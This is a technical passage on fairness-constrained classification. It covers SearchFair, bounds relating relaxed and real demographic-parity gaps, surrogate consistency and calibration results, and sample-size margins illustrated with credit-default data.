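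One objection to these experiments is that the kernel width and the penalty were chosen for accuracy alone. In the supplement, Lohaus and colleagues tried a procedure from Donini and colleagues that discards every setting with less than 90% of the best accuracy and picks the fairest of the rest. This greatly improved the results of the linear constraint on most datasets, though the constraint still failed on CelebA with a linear kernel. They dislike the procedure because one can no longer tell whether the constraint or the tuning produced the fairness. That may not matter to a developer who only needs a fair model, but the procedure works because it measures each candidate's real fairness gap.

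More recent results with linear models are also mixed. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* penalises differences in mean score and then measures the gap in decisions for 9,045 held-out people from Adult. Raising λ from 0 to 2 cut that gap by 41%, and accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points for logistic regression and 0.9 for a smoothed support vector machine. The linear surrogate can therefore reduce the gap with a modest loss of accuracy, but here it left well over half of it. The paper leaves the conditions that connect equal mean scores to equal decision rates for future work.

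### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues' own method keeps the convex relaxation but doesn't rely on its value. SearchFair minimises

(training loss) + λR(f) + β‖f‖²,

where R is a signed relaxed gap such as G, and β controls the penalty on complicated functions. If R is G, raising λ lowers B's scores relative to A's, and at some point the real gap should change from positive to negative. The algorithm searches for that point:

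1. Train with λ = 0 and compute the real gap. If it favours B, use G for R. If it favours A, use the version with the groups swapped, H.
2. Train with λ = 1 and check that the real gap now has the opposite sign. If it doesn't, try another upper value for λ or another relaxation.
3. Train with λ halfway between the two values. Keep the new value in place of whichever end has a gap of the same sign.
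4. Repeat step 3 a fixed number of times, then return the end with the smaller real gap.

Suppose the gap is 0.25 at λ = 0 and −0.40 at λ = 1. If it is −0.10 at λ = 0.5, the search continues between 0 and 0.5. In the experiments, ten halvings narrowed the interval to about 0.001, using 12 training runs in total. The bisection in the previous section, which was used to reach a limit on the relaxed gap, differs only in the quantity that decides which half to keep.

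SearchFair comes with a proof that a suitable λ exists. The proof has three steps.

First, the trained model changes continuously with λ. The term β‖f‖² makes the objective strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least some m > 0 in every direction. If R stays between −M and M, the solutions for λ and λ′ are at most

√(8M|λ − λ′|/m)

apart. Cutting the change in λ by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the largest possible movement by a factor of ten.

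Second, the real gap changes continuously with the model if the features have a continuous distribution and almost nobody has a score of exactly zero. A small change in the model then moves only a small share of people across the threshold.

Third, a continuous function that is positive at one value of λ and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them.

This argument works for any convex R that produces gaps of both signs, so it doesn't matter that G is a poor estimate of the gap. But the argument applies to the population, while the algorithm can only measure the gap on a sample, where the gap changes in small jumps. The jumps are larger if the features are a few yes/no answers, because everyone with the same answers crosses the threshold together. The gap can then change sign without coming close to zero.

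The held-out results for demographic parity were:

| Dataset and kernel | Real gap | Error | Error of a constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.02 | 19% | 48% |
| Adult, linear | 0.00 | 24% | 24% |
| Adult, Gaussian | 0.01 | 24% | 24% |
| Dutch census, Gaussian | 0.02 | 23% | 48% |
| COMPAS, Gaussian | 0.07 | 40% | 46% |
| Communities and Crime, Gaussian | 0.02 | 32% | 34% |

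On Adult with a linear kernel, the linear constraint also reached a gap of zero. In the other five rows, SearchFair's gap was smaller than the linear constraint's. A non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues did about as well as SearchFair, with gaps between 0.00 and 0.05 in these six rows. The CelebA classifier has a difference in mean scores of 0.42, so a linear constraint with any limit below 0.42 would have excluded it. On German Credit, the sixth dataset, the unconstrained gap was already about 0.05, and with 300 test cases no method noticeably improved on it.

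On Adult, however, SearchFair was no more accurate than giving everyone the same decision, and on Communities and Crime it was only slightly more accurate. The proof doesn't cover accuracy, and a constant classifier has a gap of exactly zero. A developer who can accept a small gap should therefore stop the search earlier. The training loss never falls as λ rises, so the best choice is the smallest λ that brings the real gap within the tolerance. Bisection may miss this λ because the real gap, unlike the relaxed gap, need not fall steadily as λ rises.

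A small gap on the training data also does not guarantee a small gap on new data. On Communities and Crime, with 1,500 training examples and a Gaussian kernel, SearchFair's equal opportunity gap averaged 0.30 on held-out data, compared with 0.65 without any constraint.

Lohaus and colleagues also give conditions under which a classifier that is both fair and accurate exists. For each person, take the average similarity to a set of reference people, counting those with negative labels as negative. Suppose that the share of people above some margin differs between the groups by at most a, and that at most a share r of the population falls inside the margin on either side of zero. With enough reference people, there is then very probably a classifier with low loss and a gap of at most

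a + (r + 2δ)/(smaller group's share of the population),

where δ is a small number that the user chooses, and smaller values require more reference people. With a = 0.02, r = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the bound is 0.06 for equally large groups but 0.22 if one group makes up a tenth of the population. The result concerns existence only, so SearchFair may still return a worse classifier.

### Bounding the real gap before training

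Measuring the gap requires a trained model, so Wu and colleagues wanted a limit on the relaxed gap that would guarantee fairness before training. Their bound starts from the extreme gaps from section three. RD⁺ is the largest gap in favour of B that any classifier could produce, and RD⁻ is the most negative one.

Let u(x) be how common the features x are in B relative to the whole population, and v(x) the same for A. If 30% of B and 20% of the population have these features, u is 1.5. In terms of b(x), the probability of belonging to B,

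u = b/p_B and v = (1 − b)/p_A.

Accepting a person contributes u − 1 to the gap, and rejecting them contributes v − 1. The classifier with the largest gap therefore accepts exactly those people with u > v, and its opposite has the most negative gap. Since u and v each average 1, the two extremes are equally far from zero:

RD⁺ = half the average of |u − v|, and RD⁻ = −RD⁺.

Now take the hinge. A person with score t contributes u·max(0, 1 + t) + v·max(0, 1 − t) − 1 to G. Suppose u > v, so that rejecting this person gives the smaller real gap. We can compare the two gaps as follows:

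- Accepting instead of rejecting raises the person's contribution to the real gap by u − v.
- The smallest possible contribution to G is 2v − 1, at t = −1.
- At t = 0 the contribution to G is u + v − 1, and it only rises from there. Accepting the person therefore puts their contribution at least u − v above its minimum.

The excess in G is thus at least as large as the excess in the real gap. The same holds with the roles reversed when v > u. Averaging over everyone gives

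(real gap) − RD⁻ ≤ G − G⁻,

where G⁻ is the smallest value that any score function can give G. From the second bullet and its mirror image, G⁻ = 2RD⁻ + 1.

For a general surrogate κ, Wu and colleagues replace the left side with ψ((real gap) − RD⁻). The transform ψ(μ) is the amount by which a person's relaxed contribution at a score of zero exceeds its minimum when u − v = μ. Because ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality extends the comparison from individuals to averages. For the hinge, the excess is u − v, so ψ(μ) = μ. For the exponential, ψ is a more complicated expression in μ and p_B. For the square function (1 + t)², Wu and colleagues list μ², but with equally large groups the definition gives μ²/2, so using the listed value would make the limit too loose.

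With the hinge and RD⁻ = −RD⁺, the bound simplifies to

real gap ≤ G − (1 − RD⁺).

We already knew the real gap is at most G, so the improvement is 1 − RD⁺. This is 0.033 on Adult, where RD⁺ is 0.967, and 0.484 on the Dutch data, where RD⁺ is 0.516. If every person has a unique combination of features, RD⁺ is 1 on the training data, so the bound gives no improvement.

### When both limits can hold

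To keep the real gap between −τ₂ and τ₁, we need one constraint for each side. The upper bound gives

G ≤ τ₁ + 1 − RD⁺,

and the same argument with the groups swapped gives

H ≤ τ₂ + 1 − RD⁺.

Both constraints are convex, and together they guarantee the real limits. Unfortunately, there is usually no classifier that satisfies them. As the first section showed, convexity implies G + H ≥ 2 for every classifier. The two right sides must therefore add up to at least 2, so

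τ₁ + τ₂ ≥ 2RD⁺ = RD⁺ − RD⁻.

The two tolerances must add up to at least 1.934 on the Adult data and 1.032 on the Dutch data. If the tolerances are equal, each must be at least RD⁺, the largest gap any classifier can have, so the constraint excludes no classifier.

Unequal tolerances don't help much, because whenever one is below RD⁺, the other must be above it. On Adult, for example, setting τ₁ = 0.05 forces τ₂ to be at least 1.884, a limit no classifier could violate. The bound can therefore guarantee one side of the fairness requirement, but never both when both sides restrict the classifier. When the groups are equally large, the same argument with Jensen's inequality extends the equal-tolerance result to the square and exponential pairs.

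Lohaus and colleagues had found the problem numerically. On their two-feature data, the hinge constraints had no solution for any equal tolerance up to 1.13. This cutoff needn't equal RD⁺, because they took the extreme values over linear classifiers instead of all functions. It still leads to the same conclusion, because no gap exceeds 1.

The second threshold also needs care because both published versions misprint it. Wu and colleagues' own lower bound implies that H may be at most ψ(τ₂ + RD⁺) minus the largest value of the concave relaxed gap, which is 2RD⁺ − 1 for the hinge. The earlier version by Zhang and colleagues adds this value instead of subtracting it. The 2019 conference version adds it too, and also reverses the sign of the tolerance. For equal tolerances on Adult, the effects are:

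| Version of the second constraint | Limit on H | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| As the lower bound implies | τ + 0.033 | no solution for τ below 0.967 |
| Zhang and colleagues | τ + 1.901 | solutions possible from τ = 0.033, but no useful lower limit |
| Wu and colleagues | 1.901 − τ | no solution for any τ |

The version in the middle row is the most dangerous because the solver still returns an answer. With τ = 0.05, the first constraint requires A's mean score to be at least 0.917 above B's, and the second does nothing useful to stop the classifier from favouring A.

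### The experiments on Adult and Dutch

Wu and colleagues first checked the extreme gaps. They trained four classifiers without a fairness constraint: linear regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and naive Bayes.

| | Adult | Dutch | Adult, simplified and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gap, RD⁺ | 0.967 | 0.516 | 0.046 |
| Gaps of the four classifiers | 0.316 to 0.447 | 0.144 to 0.185 | 0.000 to 0.001 |

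All the gaps lie within the predicted range. The check shows that a constraint is unnecessary at a tolerance of 0.05 only in the third column, where the researchers had reduced every feature to two values and shuffled people's sex at random.

The second experiment compared training with the logistic loss and the hinge pair to Zafar and colleagues' linear and convex-concave methods. The hinge pair reached much smaller real gaps than either method. At equal gaps, it also had a lower loss than the convex-concave method.

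However, Wu and colleagues obtained these results by tuning the limits on the relaxed gaps directly, rather than calculating those limits from a tolerance. This shows that a tuned hinge pair can work well, which is consistent with the guaranteed version being infeasible. As with SearchFair, someone still has to compute the real gap for each setting and choose among the settings.

### What to measure after training

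The essential measurement is each group's acceptance rate under the threshold and decision rule used in deployment. If a lender will approve only the top 10% of applicants, the gap in acceptance rates at a score threshold of zero is irrelevant. Anyone who later changes the threshold has to measure the rates again.

A developer should measure the final gap on data used neither to train the classifier nor to choose λ. Choosing λ by the real gap, as SearchFair does, therefore requires three samples, one for fitting, one for choosing λ and one for the final figures. The developer should also report the number of people in each group with the rates, because the measured gap has a sampling error that can be large for a small group.

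Recording both rates is better than recording only their difference, because a gap of zero may come from a constant classifier, as it did on the Adult dataset. The sign of the gap also matters if the constraint limited it in only one direction.

Finally, the developer should compare the relaxed and real gaps over several values of λ. If both gaps fall together, as they did for the linear model on the Dutch data, a tighter limit is a reasonable way to make the decisions fairer. If only the relaxed gap falls, as on CelebA, tightening the limit is unlikely to help. In that case, the developer can try a less flexible model, move the threshold, or search over λ with a different surrogate, and then measure the real gap again.

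## How far the fitted classifier can be from the best one

Measuring the real gap shows whether a classifier is fair enough, but another classifier with the same gap might make fewer errors. The difference is the excess risk, the classifier's height above the exact trade-off curve. It has three sources:

- Surrogate error: training minimises a convex function of the scores, and its minimum may produce the wrong decisions even for someone who knows the whole population and can use any score function.
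- Model error: the best decision rule may lie outside the chosen class of models, such as scores that are linear in the features.
- Sampling error: the training data are only a sample, so the model that looks best on them may not be the best in the population.

More data reduces only the sampling error. A more flexible class of models reduces the model error but usually increases the sampling error.

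### The penalised risk

Song and colleagues analyse the surrogate error for an objective with a fixed penalty weight λ. For demographic parity, they start from the cost-weighted error and subtract λ times

p_A × P(member of B and rejected) + p_B × P(member of A and accepted).

Each probability is a group's share of the population times a rate within the group, so this sum equals p_A p_B(1 − gap). Apart from a constant, they therefore minimise

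(cost-weighted error) + λ p_A p_B × gap.

With α = 1/2, the cost-weighted error is half the error rate, so at a given gap, an excess of 0.01 in cost-weighted error means two percentage points more errors. The gap is signed, so too large a λ makes the classifier favour A.

Accepting a person with features x instead of rejecting them lowers the penalised risk by

D(x) = η(x) − α − λ(b(x) − p_B),

where η(x) is again the probability of a positive label and b(x) the probability of belonging to B. The best rule accepts everyone with D(x) > 0. For α = 1/2, this is the attribute-blind rule from the section on the exact trade-off, with λ = t/(2p_A p_B). If the classifier can see membership, b(x) is simply 1 or 0. Every wrong decision adds |D(x)|, so the excess penalised risk is the average of |D(x)| over the population, with correct decisions counted as zero.

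### When the surrogate leads to the right decisions

Let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the surrogate losses for positive and negative labels, and let g_B and g_A be the fairness surrogates for the two groups. The expected surrogate objective for one person with score t is

C(t) = ηℓ₊(t) + (1 − η)ℓ₋(t) − λ[b g_B(t) + (1 − b)g_A(t)].

If C is convex and slopes downwards at zero, its minimum is at a positive score. If it slopes upwards there, the minimum is at a negative score. The surrogate therefore leads to the right decision if C′(0) is negative whenever D is positive, and positive whenever D is negative. Both C′(0) and D are linear in η and b, so this requirement reduces to three conditions on the slopes at zero:

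| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| ℓ₊′(0) < ℓ₋′(0) | Even without a fairness term, the loss does not favour accepting the people most likely to have positive labels |
| ℓ₊′(0) − ℓ₋′(0) = g_B′(0) − g_A′(0) | λ has a different strength in the surrogate objective than in the exact one |
| αℓ₊′(0) + (1 − α)ℓ₋′(0) = λ[p_B g_B′(0) + p_A g_A′(0)] | The threshold is in the wrong place |

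When the last two conditions hold, C′(0) equals D(ℓ₊′(0) − ℓ₋′(0)), which the first condition makes negative. Song and colleagues prove that the conditions are necessary and sufficient for Fisher consistency if C is strictly convex. For equal opportunity, they derive a similar set of conditions, which reduces to the one above when both sides of the last condition are zero.

Some failures are easy to repair. The ordinary hinge loss has slopes of −1 and 1 at zero, a difference of −2, while the linear fairness term below has a difference of −1. Together they give the best decisions for λ/2 instead of λ, which doesn't matter if the developer tunes λ by measuring the real gap. A misplaced threshold is more serious. If a missed positive counts four times as much as a false positive, α is 0.2, but an unweighted logistic loss still puts the threshold at 1/2 when λ = 0, so the loss has to include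 the weights.

A pair of surrogates that fails these conditions can still work on some populations. Song and colleagues give an example with two kinds of people, one with η = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the other with η = 0.4 and b = 0.2. With λ = 1, a pair of squared losses that violates the conditions still leads to the right decision for both. The conditions are necessary only if the pair must work for every combination of η and b in some region around η = α and b = p_B.

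### Logistic regression with the linear fairness term

For logistic regression with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint turned into a penalty, the fairness surrogates are g_B(t) = −p_A t and g_A(t) = p_B t. The full objective is then

(average logistic loss) + λ p_A p_B(m_B − m_A).

The logistic loss replaces the cost-weighted error in the exact objective, and the difference in mean scores replaces the gap. The logistic slopes are −1/2 and 1/2, and the fairness slopes are −p_A and p_B. In each case, the first slope minus the second is −1. With α = 1/2, both sides of the last condition are zero, so this pair of surrogates is Fisher consistent.

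We can also find the best score directly. Since log(1 + e^(−t)) = log(1 + e^t) − t, the objective for one person simplifies to

C(t) = log(1 + e^t) − St, where S = η − λ(b − p_B).

Its derivative is σ(t) − S, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If S lies between 0 and 1, the minimum t* satisfies

σ(t*) = S, or t* = log(S/(1 − S)).

This score is positive exactly when S > 1/2, that is, when D > 0. Logistic regression normally makes σ(t) equal to the probability of a positive label. The fairness term moves this target down for people who are more likely than average to belong to B and up for everyone else.

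Take a person with η = 0.6 and b = 0.8, in a population with p_B = 0.5. Without a fairness term, S is 0.6, the best score is 0.41, and the classifier accepts them. With λ = 0.6,

S = 0.6 − 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.42.

The best score is now −0.32, so the classifier rejects them. The exact rule also rejects them, because their threshold is 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68.

### From surrogate excess to excess risk

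Fisher consistency concerns the exact minimum of the surrogate objective, which no real training run reaches. Song and colleagues therefore also prove a calibration inequality, which bounds the excess penalised risk by the surrogate excess. The surrogate excess is the amount by which the surrogate objective exceeds its minimum over all functions.

Consider the same person again. With S = 0.42, accepting them is a mistake that adds |D| = 0.08 to the penalised risk. Because C is convex and has its minimum at −0.32, the cheapest score on the wrong side is zero. There C equals log 2, or 0.6931, while its minimum is

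−S log S − (1 − S)log(1 − S) = 0.6803.

A wrong decision about this person therefore adds at least 0.0129 to the surrogate objective. In general, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

log 2 + S log S + (1 − S)log(1 − S) ≥ 2(S − 1/2)² = 2D².

A mistake that adds |D| to the penalised risk thus adds at least 2D² to the surrogate. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so averaging over the population gives 2(excess)² ≤ surrogate excess, or

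excess penalised risk ≤ √(surrogate excess/2).

For this person, the bound is 0.0802 at a score of zero, almost equal to the true excess of 0.08. At their original score of 0.41, the surrogate excess rises to 0.066 and the bound to 0.18, although the true excess is still 0.08. Because of the square root, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 also requires training to bring the surrogate objective to within 0.0002 of its minimum over all functions.

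For other losses, Song and colleagues find the smallest surrogate excess that a wrong decision can produce for a given |D|. To get the bound, they invert the largest convex function that never exceeds this minimum. The bound is at least as tight when the classifier takes membership as an input, because b is then only 0 or 1, which leaves fewer cases to cover.

The table gives their results for α = 1/2, where E is the surrogate excess. The last three rows also assume that the two groups are the same size or, for equal opportunity, that they have the same number of positive labels. The losses in these rows have a factor of 1/2.

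| Loss | Fairness term | Target and membership | Excess is at most | Range of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | linear | demographic parity, hidden | √(E/2) | below a limit |
| Logistic | logistic | demographic parity, visible | √((1 − λ)E) | below a limit |
| Hinge | linear | equal opportunity, hidden | E | below a limit |
| Exponential | linear | equal opportunity, visible | √(20E/19) | up to the share of positive labels |

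The hinge loss has the best bound for small E because its bound has no square root. If the surrogate excess is 0.01, the excess risk is at most 0.01 with the hinge loss and at most 0.07 with the logistic loss in the top row.

### The largest usable penalty weight

The limit on λ arises because the linear fairness term can overpower the loss. Suppose a person has η = 0.1 and b = 0.8, again with p_B = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. Then S = −0.08 and

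C(t) = log(1 + e^t) + 0.08t.

As t falls, the logarithm approaches zero while 0.08t keeps falling, so C has no minimum. It is about −0.8 at a score of −10 and about −8 at −100. Every classifier then has an infinite surrogate excess, so the calibration inequality becomes meaningless. This happens even though the person would be rejected with or without the fairness term.

To avoid this, S must lie between 0 and 1 for everyone. The limit λ_max is therefore the smallest value in the population of

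- η/(b − p_B), for people with b > p_B;
- (1 − η)/(p_B − b), for people with b < p_B.

The person with η = 0.6 allows any λ below 2, but the one with η = 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.33.

If group membership is an input to the classifier, λ raises B's threshold by λp_A. The theorem requires S > 0, so it only covers increases smaller than the lowest η in B. In the uniform example from the section on the exact trade-off, the lowest η in B is 0.2 and parity requires an increase of 0.1, so the theorem applies. If some members of B had almost no chance of a positive label, the theorem would cover only very small increases.

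The exponential loss has no such limit, because e^t and e^(−t) eventually outgrow any linear term. Song and colleagues restrict λ in the last row of the table only to obtain the constant 20/19. A ridge penalty also guarantees a minimum, but the fitted scores then depend on its strength, and the theorem doesn't cover them when λ exceeds λ_max.

### The simulation

Song and colleagues tested the logistic version on simulated data with equally many positive and negative labels and two normally distributed features, which they restricted to values between −6 and 6. Without this restriction, λ_max would be zero, because some likely members of B would have η arbitrarily close to 0. The restriction raises λ_max to 1.1808. This limit comes from a person with η ≈ 0.190 and b ≈ 0.675. Since p_B is 0.514, the ratio for that person is 0.190/(0.675 − 0.514) ≈ 1.18.

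The researchers started from a reference setting of α = 1/2, λ = 0.6 and a group parameter equal to p_B, and varied these values one at a time, using 20,000 examples and 20 repetitions. In each case, the excess risk was lowest at the reference setting. As λ increased, the excess risk stayed small below λ_max and rose steeply above it. A second simulation, with the exponential loss and equal opportunity, also had its lowest excess risk at the reference setting.

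These results fairly test the slope conditions and λ_max, but not model error. The fitted score was a constant plus a weighted sum of the true η and the true b, so the class of models contained the best decision rule. A developer with ordinary features cannot be sure that their class of models does.

### Why the linear relaxation can still fail

The positive result is compatible with the failures of the linear constraint on real data because the theorem compares decisions at a fixed λ, while a developer usually limits the relaxed gap.

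For every λ below λ_max, the best unrestricted score function gives decisions that lie on the exact trade-off curve. In the uniform example with visible membership, λ = 0.2 gives S = η − 0.1 in B and S = η + 0.1 in A. The thresholds on η are then 0.6 in B and 0.4 in A, which are the best ones for parity. S also has the same distribution in both groups, so the gap under the linear relaxation is zero.

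It fails on a different population. Suppose the groups are equally large and everyone in B has η = 0.7, while half of A has η = 0.95 and the other half has η = 0.3. Without a fairness term, the results are:

| | Scores | Mean score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 100% |
| A | 2.94 and −0.85 | 1.05 | 50% |

The classifier favours B by 50 percentage points, but the relaxed gap is −0.20, which indicates a small advantage for A. A linear constraint with a limit of 0.25 would therefore leave the classifier unchanged. The decisions are still the best possible for λ = 0, as the theorem guarantees. They lie on the trade-off curve, but at a point the developer didn't want.

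Raising λ doesn't solve the problem here. The exact rule changes its decisions only when λ reaches 0.4, but the members of A with η = 0.95 lower λ_max to 0.1. For λ between 0.1 and 0.4, the surrogate problem has no solution, although the exact problem does.

This may explain part of the failure of the Gaussian-kernel models in the previous section. These models can approximate almost any function, so they have little model error. They can equalise the mean scores at a λ far too small to equalise the decisions.

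Less flexible models have an additional problem because one person's score can restrict another's. The theorem avoids this by allowing every measurable function of the features. In a linear model, the same weights determine everyone's score, and people far from the threshold can outweigh the rest. Suppose 90% of people have x = 1 and η = 0.6, and 10% have x = 10 and η = 0.2. The score is wx, so the model must either accept everyone or reject everyone.

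| Rule | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Best rule of any kind: accept x = 1, reject x = 10 | 38% |
| Best rule in the class: accept everyone | 44% |
| Rule that minimises the logistic loss in the class: reject everyone | 56% |

At w = 0, the slope of the average logistic loss is 0.9 × 1 × (0.5 − 0.6) + 0.1 × 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.21. The slope is positive, so the loss is minimized at a negative w, and the classifier rejects everyone. Restricting the class raises the error by 6 percentage points, and using the surrogate within that class adds another 12, even though the logistic loss is Fisher consistent and there is no fairness term. A linear fairness term also weights people by their distance from the threshold, as in the two-feature counterexample from the previous section.

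The calibration inequality still holds for a restricted model, but the surrogate excess in it is relative to the minimum over all functions. If the best linear model's surrogate risk is 0.02 above that minimum, the bound for logistic regression can't fall below √0.01 = 0.1, or 20 percentage points of error rate at a fixed gap, however much data the developer collects.

### Sampling error in the constrained problem

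The best-known result on the sampling error concerns a model chosen from a fixed class under a fairness constraint. In *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) study equal opportunity for two groups. They assume that the training examples are independent draws from the population and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on n examples is within a margin Δ(n) of the expected loss for all models in the class at once. This margin shrinks to zero as n grows.

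For linear or kernel models with bounded weights and a loss whose slope is bounded, Δ(n) shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. A model flexible enough to memorise any sample does not meet this assumption.

Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of people with positive labels in each group. The developer wants a gap of at most τ but trains with the looser limit

c = τ + Δ(n_A) + Δ(n_B).

Let f* be the best model in the class whose population gap is at most τ. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the fitted model satisfies both

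- (its risk) − (risk of f*) ≤ 2Δ(n);
- its gap ≤ τ + 2Δ(n_A) + 2Δ(n_B).

The proof has three steps:

1. The measured gap of f* exceeds its true gap by at most Δ(n_A) + Δ(n_B), so f* satisfies the looser limit on the training data.
2. The fitted model has the lowest training loss under that limit, so its training loss is no higher than that of f*. Each model's training loss is within Δ(n) of its risk, which gives 2Δ(n).
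3. The fitted model's measured gap is at most c, and its true gap is at most Δ(n_A) + Δ(n_B) larger.

The looser limit keeps f* among the allowed models but lets the fitted model exceed the tolerance. A developer who must stay within τ can instead tighten the limit to τ − Δ(n_A) − Δ(n_B) in training. By the same steps, the true gap is then at most τ, but the risk guarantee is relative to the best model at the stricter tolerance τ − 2Δ(n_A) − 2Δ(n_B). If that tolerance is negative, there may be no such model.

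### What the bounds measure

The theorem applies to whichever loss the problem uses. With the 0–1 loss, it bounds the real risk and the real gap, but training requires solving the non-convex problem. Training is convex with the hinge loss and the linear constraint, but the theorem then bounds the hinge risk and the relaxed gap instead.

Donini and colleagues bound the gap in real decisions by adding the correction term from the previous section to the relaxed gap. To compute the correction, they average sign(f) − f over the people with positive labels in each group, then take half the sum of the two averages' absolute values. If all eight applicants from the first section had positive labels, the averages would be −0.5 in A and 0.5 in B, so the correction would be 0.5. The relaxed gap is zero, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the real gap.

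For accuracy, Donini and colleagues use the fact that the hinge loss is never below the 0–1 loss. This bounds the classifier's error rate, but not how far that rate exceeds the best fair classifier's. If everyone has η = 0.7, the lowest possible error rate is 30% and the lowest possible hinge risk is 0.6, so even a perfect fit would guarantee only an error rate of at most 60%. They conclude that the convex solution is close to the best fair classifier under these conditions, but that follows only when the hinge risk is small.

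### More groups and outcomes

*General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, by Oneto, Donini and Pontil, extends the theorem to any number of groups and to numerical outcomes or attributes, such as grades or age. They divide the outcome into K ranges and the attribute into Q ranges, then compare the average loss of every pair of groups within each outcome range. The fairness bound adds up the sampling margins for every group in every outcome range.

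Oneto and colleagues replace δ in each margin with δ/(4KQ² + 2) so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. The training limit needs the same replacement, although the published theorem keeps the original δ there. The replacement has little effect because the margin grows with √ln(1/δ). For equalized odds with two groups, K and Q are both 2, so the divisor is 34.

The size of the cells matters much more. Oneto and colleagues summarise the rate as √(ln(1/δ)/n), and Oneto and Chiappa repeat this in their review. But n is the size of the whole dataset, while the margins in the fairness bound depend on the size of each cell. The summary is accurate only if every cell grows in proportion to the dataset. Even then, a rare group makes the constant large.

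Newer results compare the fitted classifier directly with the true optimum. Zhang and colleagues bound both the fairness violation and the excess risk for multi-class problems, but their classifier is built from estimated probabilities instead of a convex relaxation.

### A sample-size example

A cell can be small even in a large dataset. The credit records in Song and colleagues' case study cover 150,000 borrowers, of whom about 10,026 have the positive label, serious delinquency. Only about 217 of these delinquent borrowers were under 25, so an equal opportunity constraint between younger and older borrowers has to estimate the younger group's true positive rate from about 217 people.

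For the linear constraint, the sampling error of a group's mean score comes entirely from the error in its mean feature vector. Suppose that all feature vectors and the weight vector have length at most 1, so that scores lie between −1 and 1. Measure the relaxed gap as half the difference in mean scores, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard concentration inequality then gives

Δ(n) = (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/(2√n).

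For 95% confidence in Donini and colleagues' theorem, 6δ = 0.05, so Δ(n) is about 2.05/√n.

| Delinquent borrowers | Number | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 217 | 0.139 |
| 25 or older | 9,809 | 0.021 |

The theorem guarantees a relaxed gap of at most τ + 2 × (0.139 + 0.021), or τ + 0.32, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the relaxed gap could be as large as 0.37. The risk bound uses all 150,000 records and, under the same assumptions, puts the excess hinge risk below 0.03. The dataset is therefore large enough for a useful guarantee on the hinge risk but far too small for one on fairness.

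To reduce the fairness margin from 0.32 to 0.05, the developer would need about 8,800 delinquent borrowers under 25, which would require about 6.1 million records if the proportions stayed the same. Collecting data on the rare group is more efficient. Adding 100,000 older borrowers reduces the margin only from 0.32 to 0.31, while adding 217 young delinquent borrowers reduces it to 0.24.

These margins are worst-case figures that hold for every model in the class, and actual errors are usually smaller. Donini and colleagues trained a standard linear support vector machine and a constrained one on simulated data with 200 positive examples in one group and 1,000 in the other. Samples of that size give a margin of 0.42 under the assumptions of the credit example. The standard machine tended to reject members of the smaller group, while the constrained one had similar true positive rates in both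 groups and remained fairly accurate.

A developer who has already chosen a model needs only that model's error, measured on new data. If the model flags half of the young delinquent borrowers and the developer tests it on 217 of them, the 95% margin of error for that rate is about 6.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 1,540 such borrowers. Testing on all 217 would leave none for training, so the developer would have to use cross-validation or collect more data.

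## Choosing the tolerance and tracing the trade-off

A fairness requirement usually sets a tolerance τ for the real gap, but the training problem takes a penalty weight λ or a limit c on the relaxed gap. Developers therefore train a series of models with different values of λ or c, measure the risk and real gap of each, and choose one. The same measurements give an estimate of the trade-off curve that this kind of model can reach.

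### The sweep

1. Split the data into three parts, for training, selection and confirmation, with the same proportions of each group and label in each part.
2. Write down the rule for choosing a model, including τ.
3. Train one model for each λ (or c) on a grid, starting with λ = 0.
4. Measure each model's risk and signed gap on the selection data, using the threshold planned for deployment.
5. Discard the dominated models and apply the rule to the rest.
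6. Measure the chosen model once on the confirmation data and report those figures.

Since λ has no natural scale, it is easiest to start with a coarse grid in which each value is double the last, then add values where the gap changes. The grid need not be so fine that neighbouring models differ by much less than the sampling error.

For example, a model with 21% errors and a gap of 0.05 dominates one with 22% errors and a gap of 0.06. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "Pareto front" for the models that no other model dominates.

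If the requirement is a fixed limit, the natural rule is to choose the lowest-risk model among those whose gap is below τ by a stated margin. Without a fixed limit, a developer might choose the model with the smallest gap among those whose error rate is within half a percentage point of the lowest. Either rule works, but a developer who switches between them after seeing the results can justify almost any model on the front. The confirmation data can be used only once, because if the chosen model fails and the developer tries the next one on the same data, those data are being used for selection.

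### Converting a relaxed limit into a real one

Padh and colleagues use the same τ to limit the real gap and two relaxed gaps, although these quantities have different units and no constant factor converts one into another. Suppose training lowers every score in group B by a small amount δ. The difference in mean scores falls by δ, while the real gap falls by the share of B with scores between 0 and δ, which is roughly δ times the density of B's scores at the threshold. Lowering the scores by 0.1 therefore reduces the real gap by about 4 percentage points if the density is 0.4 per unit of score, but by only about half a point if the density is 0.05.

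This density depends on the features, the ridge penalty and the loss, and it changes during the sweep as λ reshapes the scores. Training also moves some people's scores much more than others'. A developer therefore has to measure how c translates into the real gap. If c = 0.2 gives a real gap of 0.045 on the selection data and c = 0.1 gives 0.030, one who wants 0.040 can try c = 0.17 and measure again. The result applies only to that model and dataset, so retraining on new data requires recalibrating c.

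### The credit-default study

Song and colleagues ran such a sweep on the credit records from the previous section, dividing borrowers into those under 25 and everyone else. Because the positive label is serious delinquency, a positive decision flags the borrower as a bad risk. Equal opportunity therefore requires the model to detect delinquent borrowers at the same rate in both age groups. It does not protect young borrowers who would repay, so a lender concerned about their access to credit would have to treat repayment as the positive label.

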